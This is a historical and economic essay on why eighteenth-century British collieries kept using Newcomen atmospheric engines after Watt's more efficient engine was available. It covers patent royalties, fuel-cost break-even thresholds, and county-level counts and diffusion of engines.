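These payments varied partly because they covered different things, but the Proprietors also seem to have charged as much as they thought each owner would pay. Stonier Parrott, who had worked closely with them, turned against them in 1725 and accused them of taking £400 a year from some collieries and £20 from others just as good. Parrott was campaigning to have the patent repealed and may have picked extreme cases. Still, the £420 at Griff and the £80 at Edmonstone make his accusation believable.

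Some northern owners decided to wait for the patent to expire. As the date approached in 1733, Sir Henry Liddell and another coal owner formally objected to any renewal and hired lawyers to fight it.

### Building and tending the engine

The owners of Farnacres wanted an engine that could raise 200 hogsheads an hour, more than twice the water they then had. John Meres, who handled the Proprietors' correspondence, quoted them about £250 in 1717, excluding the engine house and pipes. A cylinder of "pot metal" cost 1s 4d a pound, about four times as much as an iron one. But iron was more likely to break, was worthless once broken, and would not last if the mine water was acid. Boilers offered a bigger saving. Parrott had paid £150 for a copper one, then made another of the same size for about £37 from the iron plates that salt makers used for their pans.

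Later engines were bigger and cost far more. In 1770, Newdigate's engineers estimated that a new atmospheric engine at Griff would cost £2,500. When the Hawkesbury partners complained about the price of their Watt engine in 1777, Boulton and Watt replied that less powerful engines cost £4,500 each.

Water power was not necessarily cheaper to install. In 1705, before the engine was available, Griff's owner planned to drain the pits with a large waterwheel. The wheel and its feed channel, more than a mile long, would have cost £2,360.

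An attendant's wages were small by comparison. The Griff tenants paid their engine tender 7 shillings a week, or about £18 a year. Repairs are harder to estimate because they depended so much on luck and care. Austhorpe went through about a boiler a year. If each replacement cost around Parrott's £150, boilers would have taken more than half of the £250 that the patent holders were receiving, before subtracting whatever the old copper sold for.

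Owners also lost money while they waited. In February 1718 Meres warned that an iron cylinder 24 inches across would take about six months. Liddell and his partners signed an agreement for an engine at Park colliery in 1715, but by 1722 they had no working engine there or at Farnacres. At a third colliery, Heaton, they paid more than £2,400 in rent while the coal lay under water. An engine started running at Heaton in April 1729, but it soon stopped because there was too little surface water to supply it.

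### Engines against horses

Newcomen's 1714 contract provides a check on Desaguliers's claim that the engine at Griff cost no more than £150 a year to run. If a hogshead held 63 wine gallons, raising 70 hogsheads an hour through 47 yards takes about 2.6 horsepower. Merchants and Mechanics gives the early engines' consumption as 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At that rate, the engine, working day and night, would have burned about 460 tons a year, worth £123 at the price of large coal. Paying an attendant £18 would leave £9 of the £150 for repairs.

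A bill of £150 is just possible at full price if the engine did no more than the contract required. If it was as powerful as the Dudley engine, it would have burned about 970 tons, and the bill would have stayed under £150 only if the colliery valued its fuel at no more than half the price of large coal, which it may well have done if the engine burned slack.

Desaguliers's comparison leaves out the royalty, as do later versions, such as the one in *The Triumvirate*, an essay on coal, iron and steam. With the £420 licence included, the engine cost about £570 a year, against £900 for the horses. This saved £330, a little over a third of the horses' cost, rather than £750, or five-sixths. Collieries could save the full £750 only after the patent expired.

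The owners of Farnacres sank a pit and met 80 hogsheads of water an hour at about 25 fathoms below the drainage level, which Liddell said was "more than we could afford to draw with horses". They stopped work, having already spent a good part of the £3,000 to £4,000 that the colliery would eventually cost them. On the same assumptions as at Griff, an engine would have needed about 560 tons of coal a year to raise that water. At Farnacres's average selling price, this coal was worth around £80, roughly half the royalty Liddell was offering. Fuel, royalty and an attendant would have cost about £250 a year, and Liddell expected to sell between £2,600 and £3,000 worth of coal. The colliery could have afforded an engine even with very poor coal to sell, but the Proprietors did not deliver one.

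Galloway cites a description, published in 1739, of a French colliery engine that allows a comparison in labour instead of money. At the mine, at Fresnes near Condé, fifty horses and twenty men had worked day and night to keep the water down. The engine, with one attendant, cleared a week's water in 48 hours, so it needed fuel for only two days in seven.

Savery estimated in *The Miner's Friend* that a mine had to keep ten or twelve horses for every two at work (quoted in Ptak, 2011, *The incredible and useless dog engines of 1895 and 1939 continued*). At that ratio, only eight to ten of Griff's fifty horses would have been working at a time. Savery was selling a replacement for horses and may have exaggerated.

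Histories of the steam engine often give a much larger number of horses. *Merchants and Mechanics*, citing David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), reports 500 horses raising water at a single unnamed Warwickshire colliery. Griff's fifty horses cost £900 a year, or about £18 each, so 500 would have cost £9,000 a year. Griff's total sales in 1704–5, at 5s 4d a ton, came to about £4,300. No colliery could have spent twice its income on horses for long, so someone most likely added a zero to Griff's fifty.

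## Cost models and when the wasteful engine is cheaper

An efficient engine could cost more than a wasteful one to buy, repair and look after, so a fair comparison has to cover everything an engine cost in a year. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a conference paper on nineteenth-century engines, counts five items: interest, depreciation, repairs, the engineman's wages and fuel. Interest and depreciation together are the capital charge, which spreads the price of the engine over its life. Repairs and wages are the upkeep. So:

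annual cost = capital charge + upkeep + (tons of coal burned × price per ton)

Call the capital charge *K*, the upkeep *U*, the coal burned *T* and the price of coal *p*. If 1 stands for the atmospheric engine and 2 for the Watt engine, the two cost the same when

K₁ + U₁ + T₁p = K₂ + U₂ + T₂p

Solving for *p* gives the threshold price, above which the more efficient engine is the cheaper choice:

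threshold price = [(K₂ + U₂) − (K₁ + U₁)] ÷ (T₁ − T₂)

The break-even price of coal is the extra yearly cost of owning and maintaining the Watt engine divided by the tons of coal it saves each year. If the engine costs £100 a year more to own and maintain and saves 400 tons, coal must be worth at least 5 shillings a ton for the savings to cover the extra cost.

Each term depends on the mine as well as the engine. A £1,000 loan at 5 per cent costs about £80 a year to repay over twenty years but £282 a year over four, so an owner who expected a pit to close soon had good reason to buy the cheaper engine. Running time matters too, because a more efficient engine saves coal only while it runs. The French engine at Fresnes cleared a week's water in 48 hours, so it ran for about 2,500 hours a year. The threshold would be nearly three times as high at that running time as at 7,200 hours a year.

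### A worked example

Suppose a colliery needs 20 horsepower for 7,200 hours a year, or 300 days of continuous pumping. Twenty horsepower is close to the average power of the engines Smeaton found working around Newcastle. An atmospheric engine as good as Smeaton's own at Long Benton, with a duty of 9.45 million, would burn about 1,156 tons of coal a year. A Watt engine with a duty of 26 million would burn about 420 tons, a saving of 736 tons.

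The value of those 736 tons depends on the price of coal. The table also deducts the third of the saving that Boulton and Watt charged for the use of their patent.

| Price of coal per ton | Value of 736 tons saved | Boulton and Watt's third | Left to the owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6d | £18 | £6 | £12 |
| 2s | £74 | £25 | £49 |
| 5s 10d | £215 | £72 | £143 |
| 11s 3d | £414 | £138 | £276 |
| 20s | £736 | £245 | £491 |

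At 6d a ton, the Watt engine cuts coal consumption by almost two-thirds and saves £18 a year, about what Griff paid its engine tender. Even an engine that needed no coal would save only £29 a year, the atmospheric engine's whole fuel bill. As the price of coal approaches zero, so does the value of any fuel saving, and the engine that is cheapest to buy and maintain becomes the cheapest overall.

At 20 shillings, roughly the price at a Cornish mine, the same 736 tons are worth forty times as much. An owner there could pay for a much more expensive engine and still save money.

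### Boulton and Watt's third

Boulton and Watt aimed to make their profit from the fuel their engines saved. Customers in Cornwall paid for building the engine and then, according to Pole, paid the partners a third of the value of the fuel saved. Boulton proposed that the Carron Company, the Scottish ironworks, pay the same share for twenty-five years, with the coal valued at its price "delivered under the boiler".

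To work out the payment, the partners needed to know how much coal an older engine would have burned. In Cornwall they based this on a trial of two atmospheric engines at Poldice mine in August and September 1778. According to the certificate that Pole reproduces, the engines burned 14,080 bushels of coal in 61 days while making 8,640 strokes a day, or about 37 strokes to the bushel. With a counter on the new engine, the partners could convert its strokes into the coal the old engines would have needed for the same work.

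In the Carron offer, Boulton insisted on recalculating the payment if the company moved or sold the engine. Otherwise, he wrote, an engine that cost £2,000 to make might sell in Cornwall for £10,000. The engine would save the same amount of coal in either place, but coal was worth far more in Cornwall.

Because the charge leaves the owner only two-thirds of the saving, coal must be 50 percent more expensive before the Watt engine pays. The effect was greater still for an owner who could have had one of Smeaton's improved engines. The Poldice engines, used as the standard for measuring savings, had a duty of only about seven million, and Pole notes that other mine owners later complained about this. If the colliery in the example had paid on the Poldice standard, Boulton and Watt would have claimed a third of about 1,130 tons, or 377 tons. This is more than half of the 736 tons the owner would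 actually have saved by choosing their engine over Smeaton's.

Owners could replace the yearly payments with a lump sum equal to ten years' worth. Pole says the offer was unpopular in Cornwall, where buyers generally valued a mine at only three or four years' profits. An owner whose mine might close in five years had little reason to pay for ten in advance.

Where coal was cheap, a third of the saving might not repay the partners for their work. Watt told Smeaton that in such cases they would also charge a fee as engineers. The fee did not fall with the price of coal, as the share of the savings did, so it was the greatest burden for the owners with the least to gain.

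### New engines and replacements

In 1978 Nick von Tunzelmann used the available figures for fuel consumption and capital cost to calculate the coal prices above which a Watt engine was cheaper than an atmospheric engine. Nuvolari gives the thresholds for pumping engines as 5s 10d a ton for a new engine and 11s 3d for replacing a working atmospheric engine. The thresholds for engines that turned machinery were higher, at 7s 10d and 14s, because the Watt engine's fuel advantage was smaller there.

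Replacement needs dearer coal because the owner has already paid for the old engine. An owner starting from nothing must buy one engine or the other, so the fuel saving has to cover only the difference in cost. An owner with a working engine can keep it for the price of its upkeep and coal. Scrapping it does not bring back the purchase money, apart from whatever the old parts will fetch, so the saving has to cover the entire capital charge on the new engine:

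replacement threshold = [(K₂ + U₂) − U₁] ÷ (T₁ − T₂)

The calculation no longer includes the old engine's capital charge, K₁. An owner could therefore be right to keep the engine until it wore out or needed expensive repairs, even if building another like it would not be sensible.

The two thresholds also indicate what the engines cost. On these formulas, the 5s 5d gap between them represents the capital charge on the atmospheric engine, and 11s 3d represents the charge on the Watt engine plus any extra upkeep. If the old engine had no scrap value, the Watt engine must have cost about twice as much a year, excluding fuel.

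Boulton and Watt would have disputed that. Boulton told the Carron Company that for equal power the two types cost nearly the same to build. Watt told Smeaton that the new engine needed a much smaller boiler and cylinder, while the building, beam and pumps were the same. If they were right, the threshold for a new engine would have been close to zero, and even a colliery with very cheap coal should have bought one. But both men had an interest in selling engines, and in 1777 the partners at Hawkesbury colliery complained about the price of theirs. Nuvolari thinks that Watt engines were usually more expensive because they had extra parts, such as a separate condenser and air pump, and needed better workmanship.

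Nuvolari also does not say whether von Tunzelmann's thresholds allow for the payments to Boulton and Watt. If they do not, a charge of one-third would raise them from 5s 10d to 8s 9d for a new engine, and from 11s 3d to nearly 17s for a replacement. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Annual Cost of Watt vs. Newcomen Engines*, considers earlier accounts of the two engines' costs not systematic or comprehensive enough and recalculates the threshold, though he agrees that fuel was a major factor in the choice. The thresholds are a rough guide, accurate to within a few shillings at best.

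### Why collieries kept the older engine

Much colliery fuel cost less than even the lower threshold. The salt makers who bought poor coal from Farnacres probably paid a little over 2 shillings a ton. At that price, the Watt engine in the example would have saved a colliery about £80 a year in fuel, or £53 after Boulton and Watt took their third. If the colliery could not sell its slack at all, the engine would have saved little more than the labour of shovelling it.

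Griff was a closer case. Even if the colliery could have sold all its engine fuel at its 1779 prices of 8s 4d to 10s a ton, the coal was too cheap to justify scrapping a working engine, but expensive enough to favour a Watt engine at a new pit. Von Tunzelmann's thresholds therefore fit both Newdigate's decision to keep the atmospheric engines at Griff and the Hawkesbury partners' decision to add a Watt engine to theirs, though the partners worried more about flooding than fuel.

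Hawkesbury's payments also help show what its coal was worth. In September 1782 Boulton listed the yearly income from each of the firm's engines, including £217 from Hawkesbury (list printed by The Hopkin Thomas Project). If that was a third of the saving, the whole saving was £651. At Griff's prices, this would have been 1,300 to 1,560 tons of coal, about half what the district's older engines burned on average. At 2 shillings a ton, it would have been 6,510 tons, more than twice what they burned. Unless the new engine was doing the work of several old ones, Hawkesbury must have valued its coal at well above the price of waste.

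Other collieries on the list paid less. An engine at Newcastle brought in £73 and one near Dudley £70. In Cornwall, most of the working engines brought in £200 or more, and the one at Dolcoath mine brought in £720. According to the same history, Boulton and Watt were not eager to build engines at coal mines, because coal at the pithead was so cheap that their share of the saving was small. They also had plenty of other work. By May 1778 they were refusing to start any new engine before 1779, and orders from Cornwall then kept them busy for about three years. Pole cites a report that they eventually received nearly £180,000 from Cornwall for coal savings alone.

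Local builders had no such reason to avoid collieries. They could put up an atmospheric engine without a licence, since Savery's patent had expired in 1733, and they could now follow Smeaton's approach to its design. An engine with the average duty that Smeaton found around Newcastle in 1769 would have burned 1,955 tons a year to do the work in the example. Matching his Long Benton engine would have saved 799 tons, and the Watt engine would have saved a further 736. A colliery could therefore get just over half of the total saving from better proportions and workmanship, without paying Boulton and Watt.

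Adding Watt's separate condenser to old engines would have been a cheaper way to improve them, but Boulton and Watt would not allow it. When Smeaton asked permission in 1778 to fit the condenser to existing atmospheric engines, Watt replied that this would save much less fuel than a complete new engine. He added that if the firm allowed one customer to do this it would have to allow all of them, which would reduce its profits and might harm its reputation. An owner with a working engine therefore had to keep it as it was or pay for a new one. Pole, writing after the patent had expired, says engineers had often recommended an atmospheric engine with a separate condenser for places with cheap fuel, such as collieries, because it was simple.

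### What the thresholds leave out

Von Tunzelmann assumed that both engines performed as well as the best of their type. Changing that assumption shifts the threshold considerably. In the table below, the Watt engine's extra cost stays at £215 a year, which gives the threshold of 5s 10d in the example, and only the duties vary.

| Atmospheric engine's duty | Watt engine's duty | Coal saved a year | Threshold price |
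|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.45 million | 26 million | 736 tons | 5s 10d |
| 9.45 million | 18 million | 549 tons | 7s 10d |
| 5.59 million | 26 million | 1,535 tons | 2s 10d |
| 5.59 million | 18 million | 1,348 tons | 3s 2d |

Smeaton measured a duty of about 18 million in the Watt engines he tested around 1778, and a buyer who expected no better would have needed higher coal prices to justify one than the best-practice figures suggest. But the quality of the atmospheric engine makes more difference. If a local builder could only match the Newcastle average of 1769, a Watt engine would have paid for itself with coal at around 3 shillings a ton, and far fewer pits would have had coal cheap enough to favour the atmospheric engine. If careless firing was partly to blame for the low average, as Pole suspected, then a Watt engine in the same hands would have wasted coal too.

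The calculation also assumes a "perfectly rational" buyer with accurate information, which few colliery owners had in 1776. Boulton and Watt were then almost the only people who knew how their engine performed, and they obviously stood to gain from favourable figures. Buyers had better information later. Smeaton's tests confirmed the early fuel savings, and Nuvolari points out that duty and horsepower became standard measures, which gave buyers a rough way to compare the costs of different sources of power. By the 1790s, ignorance is a weaker explanation for why a colliery chose an atmospheric engine.

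Skills and repairs are harder to include in the formula. Few workshops in the 1770s could make a Watt engine's valves accurately enough, so these parts usually came from Boulton's works at Soho, near Birmingham. A colliery on the Tyne could get most repairs to an atmospheric engine done nearby, but with a Watt engine it might have to wait for a part from Soho while the pit filled with water. Even a short stoppage could cancel the fuel saving. Griff sold about £4,300 worth of coal in 1704–5, or around £12 a day. At that rate, a day and a half of lost sales would equal the £18 a year that a Watt engine would save with coal at 6d a ton.

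Boulton and Watt's early customers worried about maintenance, but their worries do not prove that Watt engines stopped more often than Newcomen engines. According to Pole, local engineers in Cornwall often built Watt engines from the partners' drawings and a printed book of directions, and only the valves and some other parts came from Soho. Workmen could evidently learn the new engine where coal was expensive enough to justify the effort. Cheap coal may therefore have been partly responsible for the shortage of skills in the coalfields, since few owners there had much reason to train men on the Watt engine or hire those who already knew it.

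An owner might also have expected a better or cheaper engine to become available. Watt's patent was due to expire in 1800, after which anyone could use the separate condenser without paying for it. In the 1720s some northern coal owners had put off buying a Newcomen engine until Savery's patent ran out, and their successors could likewise wait for Watt's to expire while keeping their old engines running. Nuvolari notes that a simple cost comparison leaves out such expectations, and also how well a new engine would fit a mine's existing equipment.

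The formula leaves out some considerations that favoured Watt. It compares two engines doing the same work, but an owner with a flooded mine might need more power than the existing engines could supply. Boulton also argued that his engine suited mines that were getting deeper. An owner could buy one large enough to drain a mine at 100 fathoms and run it economically at 50 in the meantime, because it burned less coal when it had less to lift. Boulton was trying to sell engines, but the problem was real, since a colliery that outgrew its engine had to buy another.

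### Counties around the thresholds

To test whether buyers followed these thresholds, Nuvolari compared the price of coal in each county with the proportion of Watt engines among the new engines built there between 1775 and 1800. He treated pumping engines separately from those that turned machinery. If every buyer in a county had paid the same price for coal and followed von Tunzelmann's calculation exactly, all new pumping engines would have been Watt engines where coal cost more than 5s 10d a ton, and none would have been where it cost less. The higher threshold, for replacing an existing engine, would have affected how many Watt engines a county bought but not which type its owners chose when they needed an engine anyway.

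The counties followed this pattern only loosely. Nuvolari concludes that the price of coal was one of the main influences on the choice, but most counties were between the two extremes, in a state he calls "transitional". He takes this as evidence that other things mattered too, including the slow spread of information and poor decisions by some owners. Von Tunzelmann had tentatively reached the same view.

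Some of the scatter could have appeared even if every owner had calculated perfectly. A single price for a whole county doesn't distinguish a colliery burning its own slack from a waterworks buying large coal carted twenty miles. Suppose the average price in a county is 7 shillings, but its collieries value their fuel at 2 shillings and its towns pay 12. The collieries should build atmospheric engines and the towns should buy from Watt, so the county would have both. The prices Nuvolari used are also for about 1800, while some of the engines were built twenty-five years earlier, before canals reached many of the places that later bought coal delivered by water.

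A better test would compare individual engines, valuing the coal each one burned at the price its owner could have sold it for. Few collieries left records good enough for that. The county figures support the idea that cheap coal favoured the atmospheric engine, but they cannot show how many of the owners who kept building it had worked out the cost rather than simply buying the engine they knew.

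Fuel costs did not decide every engine purchase. Watt engines spread comparatively slowly in Northumberland, which Nuvolari attributes to the low price of coal, but buyers there had still acquired twenty of them by 1800. Some may have been paying more for coal than a colliery would, and others may have wanted a more powerful pump or an engine that could turn machinery smoothly.

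## Counts of engines and where they were built

The county comparisons of coal prices and engine types depend on a list of every known steam engine built in Britain in the eighteenth century. John Robey began the list by counting individual engines, and John Kanefsky worked on it with him in the 1970s, as Kanefsky (2020) recalls in *Early Engine Database*. For each engine they tried to establish the year, county, type and industry, and sometimes the maker, cylinder size and horsepower. Their first published count, in 1980, was 2,191 engines.

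The list's compilers knew that some engines were missing. Contemporaries' remarks about the engines in particular districts suggested a total of 2,400 to 2,500. Most of the missing engines were probably small, such as winding engines in the Staffordshire coalfield. The list had grown to 2,279 entries in the version that Nuvolari used. By 2020 it had 2,175 entries for England alone, according to Satchell's *Steam Engines of England 1706-1803 GIS shapefile documentation*. The earlier version included nearly 200 atmospheric engines in Scotland and Wales, so the full list probably now has close to 2,400 entries, though some are doubtful.

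Kanefsky has worked on the list for more than forty years, keeps it online and invites corrections. A 2017 article by Kanefsky, listed in the IsisCB bibliography, reassessed the engines built before Watt's. Kanefsky has also found more engines in London than earlier counts included.

The list gives the date each engine was first erected, but not how long it ran. Only fifty-seven of the hundred or so engines on Smeaton's Newcastle list were still working, so the number built in a district can be nearly double the number in use. An engine that was sold and re-erected elsewhere could also appear twice in the versions that economists have analysed. The online version includes only each engine's first erection, and the 2020 version has separate markers for moved or rebuilt engines and for engines that may never have existed.

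### How many, and when

| Period | Atmospheric engines | Average per year | Watt engines | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1700–1733 | 97 | 4 (from 1710) | – | – |
| 1734–1774 | 442 | 11 | – | – |
| 1775–1800 | 616 | 24 | 479 | 18 |

These totals are Nuvolari's, and the count of atmospheric engines includes a few Savery pumps. The historian Jennifer Tann, who went through Boulton and Watt's papers, thought 479 was too high for Watt engines and put the number at 449.

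Engines were built nearly three times as fast after Savery's patent expired. Historians have generally blamed the Proprietors' high royalties for the slow start, and the figures fit that view. But the end of the royalty may account for only part of the increase, because more local craftsmen also learned to build engines and ironworks began to supply cheaper cylinders.

The last row matters most for the question of cheap fuel. Watt's much more efficient engine was on sale from the mid-1770s, yet over the next twenty-five years buyers chose more atmospheric engines than Watt engines, and bought atmospheric engines at more than twice the previous yearly rate. Even on Kanefsky's higher count of Watt engines, atmospheric engines made up 56 per cent of the combined total.

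The Newcomen engine's real share may have been larger. Newcomen and Boulton & Watt engines add up to 1,634 over the century, which leaves about 645 of the 2,279 in other categories. Some of these were unlicensed copies of Watt's engine or designs by other inventors, and some are of unknown type. Boulton and Watt kept good records, so an engine of unknown type is more likely to have been a local builder's than one of theirs.

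### The collieries' share

Kanefsky's website lists 22 engines for 1750. Fifteen were at collieries: four in Durham, three in Gloucestershire, two each in Northumberland, Yorkshire and Glamorgan, and one each in Somerset and Carmarthenshire. Of the other seven, five pumped water from lead, tin and copper mines, one supplied a London waterworks and one was at a country house in Cornwall.

That makes the collieries' share about two-thirds, but the sample is small and the year is unusual. Twenty-two engines is twice the average for the period, and some engines of uncertain date were probably assigned to that year because it is a round number. *Transport networks and the adoption of steam engines in England and Wales* (Bogart, Bottomley and colleagues, 2017) reports another jump in 1769. Smeaton surveyed the Newcastle engines that year, so the list may date some older engines to the year of the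 survey.

Counts of engines also don't measure power, because the engines varied widely in size. The cylinders in the 1750 entries range from 26 inches across to 66, both at collieries in the Bristol area, and the larger piston had more than six times the area of the smaller. The nine colliery engines of known size averaged 44 inches and the three at Cornish metal mines averaged 53, so collieries probably had a somewhat smaller share of the horsepower than of the engines.

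According to Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*, the Newcomen engine came to dominate colliery drainage before 1775 and was used almost as much as water power in metal mines. It was less common at ironworks, where it blew the furnaces, and rare in other industries. After 1775, cotton mills, breweries and other businesses bought engines that could turn machinery, so the collieries' share of new engines must have fallen.

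### The leading counties

The table below shows the ten counties with the most atmospheric engines, together with Warwickshire, which was one of the first to have any.

| County | First engine | Atmospheric engines to 1800 | Watt engines to 1800 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Northumberland | 1718 | 163 | 20 |
| Durham | 1717 | 103 | 18 |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 1715 | 100 | 22 |
| Lancashire | 1719 | 85 | 74 |
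| Cornwall | 1710 | 75 | 56 |
| Shropshire | 1715 | 74 | 44 |
| Derbyshire | 1717 | 62 | 4 or fewer |
| Staffordshire | 1706 | 59 | 38 |
| Gloucestershire | 1735 | 49 | 7 |
| Middlesex, including London | 1698 | 44 | 77 |
| Warwickshire | 1714 | 39 | 11 |

The earliest dates for Middlesex and Staffordshire must refer to Savery pumps. Cornwall and Middlesex, the only counties in the table without a coalfield, together had 119 atmospheric engines, about a tenth of the national total. Northumberland and Durham had 266, nearly a quarter.

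Some engines in the coalfield counties worked outside collieries. In Shropshire, ironworks used them in dry spells to keep turning the water wheels that blew the furnaces. In Lancashire and the West Riding, textile mills took up steam late in the century. The county totals show that atmospheric engines stood close to coal, but they overstate the number at the pithead.

Northumberland had eight atmospheric engines for every Watt engine, while Middlesex had nearly two Watt engines for every atmospheric one. This difference is consistent with coal being cheap in Northumberland and expensive in Middlesex, although atmospheric engines also had a head start of more than sixty years. London's breweries and other manufacturers also needed smooth rotary motion, which the Watt engine provided better.

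Counties with many atmospheric engines usually had many Watt engines too. Nuvolari ranked the counties by their number of engines of each type and found a correlation of 0.7 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. A county with a lot of industry needed a lot of power, and buyers there could choose either engine.

### The early cluster in the Midlands

An advertisement in the *London Gazette* in August 1716, quoted by The Hopkin Thomas Project, listed engines at work in Staffordshire, Warwickshire, Cornwall and Flintshire. It listed none in the great northern coalfield, which got its first engines a year or two later, although it had many flooded pits and its coal was at least as cheap as the Midlands'.

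The historian Michael Flinn, whom Nuvolari cites, found that Warwickshire and Staffordshire had far more early engines than their share of British coal output would suggest. He attributes this to the counties being the "home stronghold" of Stonier Parrott and George Sparrow, two of the tenants of Griff colliery. The two men were the Proprietors' most active licensees and took part in building more than fifteen engines. If all of these were built before 1733, they made up about one in six of the engines built under the patent. Henry Beighton, whose table of engine sizes helped other builders, worked for Parrott and Sparrow.

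The early lead of the Midlands owed a good deal to who held the licences and knew how to build the engine. Collieries near Parrott and Sparrow could get a licence, a design and experienced men from neighbours who had already drained their own pits, while those near Newcastle had to write to London or bring the same people north. Two of the Newcastle collieries, Farnacres and Park, waited years without getting an engine.

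This explains why some coalfields had more engines than others better than it explains why engines were built mainly on coalfields. Parrott, Sparrow and their customers all mined coal, and Griff's licence gave its tenants a local monopoly that was valuable only because neighbouring pits might want an engine. Cheap fuel would still have made collieries the easiest customers to satisfy. The Midlands also lost their lead, and by 1800 Northumberland had more than four times as many atmospheric engines as Warwickshire.

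Local skills may have continued to influence where engines were built after the patent expired. Nuvolari calculated Moran's *I*, a statistic that is higher when counties with many engines border one another. For atmospheric engines it was 0.167 up to 1733, 0.124 from 1734 to 1774, and 0.192 from 1775 to 1800. For Watt engines it was 0.074, too low to distinguish from a random scatter.

Cheap coal would produce such clusters because coalfields cross county borders, but so would millwrights who worked within a day or two's ride of home. Local craftsmen built most atmospheric engines, whereas Boulton and Watt sought customers all over the country. Until the early 1780s, only four ironworks could supply cast-iron cylinders: Coalbrookdale and New Willey in Shropshire, Bersham in Denbighshire and Carron in Stirlingshire. Cheap coal and skilled builders were concentrated in much the same places,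 so the statistic cannot separate their effects.

### How fast the engines spread

Nuvolari, Bart Verspagen and Nick von Tunzelmann, who had updated the digital version of the list (Satchell, Gill and Bogart, in *ArcGIS shapefile of the Steam Engines in Britain, 1706-1804*, thank them for sharing it), used it in 2011 to compare the speed at which counties took up each type of engine. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining buyers run out. On a graph, the total number built by each year makes an S-shaped curve. The simplest equation for it is the logistic:

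N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here *N(t)* is the number of engines built by year *t*, *K* is the final number, *b* is the year when the county reaches half of *K*, and *a* sets the speed of growth. A county takes about 4.4/*a* years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final number. The three economists also tried a more flexible equation in which the fastest growth need not come at the halfway point, and for each county they kept whichever curve fitted better. They included only counties with at least ten engines of the type.

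Atmospheric engines took 68 years on average to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of their final level in a county, and Watt engines took 18. Among the coal counties, Northumberland, Durham, Derbyshire and Staffordshire took between 60 and 100 years to fill with atmospheric engines, and Warwickshire took more than 100. These engines spread faster in Cornwall, Lancashire, the West Riding, Gloucestershire and four Scottish counties, which took fewer than 40 years.

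A county can have a short time on this measure and still have started late. Warwickshire had one of the first engines in the country and kept adding more for the rest of the century, so its curve is long and shallow. Most of the Scottish counties started only after the Carron ironworks opened in 1760, then built their engines within a few decades. The date of the first engines is therefore more useful than the steepness of the curve for identifying the first users of a new technology.

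The gap between 68 and 18 years is also partly due to the dates the list covers. The list ends in 1800, so the curves for atmospheric engines follow ninety years of building and those for Watt engines only twenty-five. A Watt engine curve that levelled off by 1800 had to be steep. Owners kept buying steam engines long after 1800, so the cutoff is artificial.

The estimated speed of adoption depends heavily on each county's final number of engines, which nobody observed. In the earlier version of this work, Nuvolari tried different assumptions about how close each county had come to its final number by 1800 and kept the one that fitted best. For Watt engines in Northumberland, the best fit was only 5 per cent, implying an eventual total of 400. On that assumption, going from 10 to 90 per cent would take 30 years, a slow pace that Nuvolari attributed to cheap coal. The 2011 estimates, which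 used a different method to calculate the final number, put Northumberland among the fastest counties, at under 20 years. The earlier method also implied that East Lothian would reach half its final number of atmospheric engines in 2003. Nuvolari meant these curves as summaries, not forecasts, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a county's coal price because a change of method can turn a slow county into a fast one.

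Britain acquired 95 atmospheric engines in the twenty-four years after 1710, while Savery's patent was in force. It acquired about five times as many Watt engines in the twenty-six years from 1775, under Watt's patent. The Watt engine spread faster, but by then Britain was richer and had more engineers and many more uses for power.

### Coal prices and engine numbers, 1775–1800

The 2011 study also tested whether coal prices could predict how many engines were built in a county between 1775 and 1800. It used regressions, which estimate how the number of engines changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Many counties had no engines and a few had dozens, so the economists chose negative binomial regressions, which are designed for such uneven counts.

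Besides coal prices, the regression included the number of water wheels, blast furnaces, cotton mills and wool mills, the output of coal, and the population. It also included a marker for the counties where manufacturing was growing fastest and, as a rough measure of engineering skill, the number of steam patents that residents had taken out. Not every version included every factor.

The study had actual coal prices for only 41 of the 84 counties, so it also divided all 84 into those with low prices, below about 14 shillings, and those with high prices.

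| Difference in coal price | Atmospheric engines | Watt engines |
|---|---|---|
| One shilling higher | 0.7 fewer | No significant effect |
| High-price instead of low-price county | 6.2 fewer | 3.6 fewer |

The average county built about seven atmospheric engines and six Watt engines in these years. Relative to these averages, counties with expensive coal built far fewer engines of both types. Even an efficient engine burned coal, and these counties also tended to have less of the heavy industry that needed engines.

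The atmospheric engine depended more on cheap coal than the Watt engine did, as one would expect of an engine that burned two or three times as much. This difference matters because cheap coal and coal mining occur in the same places, so a coalfield county could have had many engines because fuel cost little or because it had many wet pits. But either type of engine could drain a pit, so if drainage were the whole explanation, both types should have responded to coal prices in much the same way.

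The result is only suggestive. A significant effect for one engine but not the other does not prove that the two effects differ, especially with only 41 counties. The high-price comparison does show an effect for both, and the gap between 6.2 and 3.6 could be partly due to chance. The 14-shilling dividing line is also far above von Tunzelmann's threshold for a new Watt pumping engine, so the comparison mostly separates coalfields from places that brought in their coal.

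Coal output is included in the regression to try to hold the amount of mining constant. It had a positive effect of about the same size on both types of engine, which fits the idea that mines needed pumps of one kind or another. But coal output is a poor measure of how much water mines had to pump. Two counties could produce the same large tonnage, one from shallow pits that drained through adits and the other from deep pits that flooded every night without an engine. If the deeper coalfields also had cheaper coal, the estimated effect of price would include some of the effect of depth.

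Engines may also have made coal cheaper, which could explain some of the link between cheap coal and engines. An engine that drained a flooded seam added to the county's coal output, and this may have lowered the price there by 1800, the date of the price figures.

Engine numbers also varied with factors other than coal. Each additional steam patent in a county went with 0.4 more atmospheric engines but had no consistent link with Watt engines, which came almost entirely from one firm. This supports the argument that atmospheric engines depended on local builders, though a county with many engines would also produce more people with ideas for improving them. Counties with more water wheels had more atmospheric engines, probably because mills often used the engines to pump water back over a wheel. Each additional blast furnace went with 0.35 more Watt engines. Engines were still more concentrated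 in certain counties than the regressions could explain with all these factors included.

The regressions cover a period that begins more than sixty years after the engine at Dudley. A colliery owner in 1720 was choosing between an atmospheric engine and horses, but in 1790 the alternative was a more economical engine. The results therefore help explain why the older engine survived, but are little help in explaining why collieries first bought it.

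### Parishes with coal

County averages mix pits with distant towns, so Bogart and colleagues used a map of the engines to make the same kind of comparison between some 9,500 parishes or similar small areas in England and Wales. Their draft, which they call extremely preliminary, tests which of these areas acquired at least one engine between 1771 and 1800. Only about 3 per cent did, and about 8 per cent of all the areas had coal at or near the surface.

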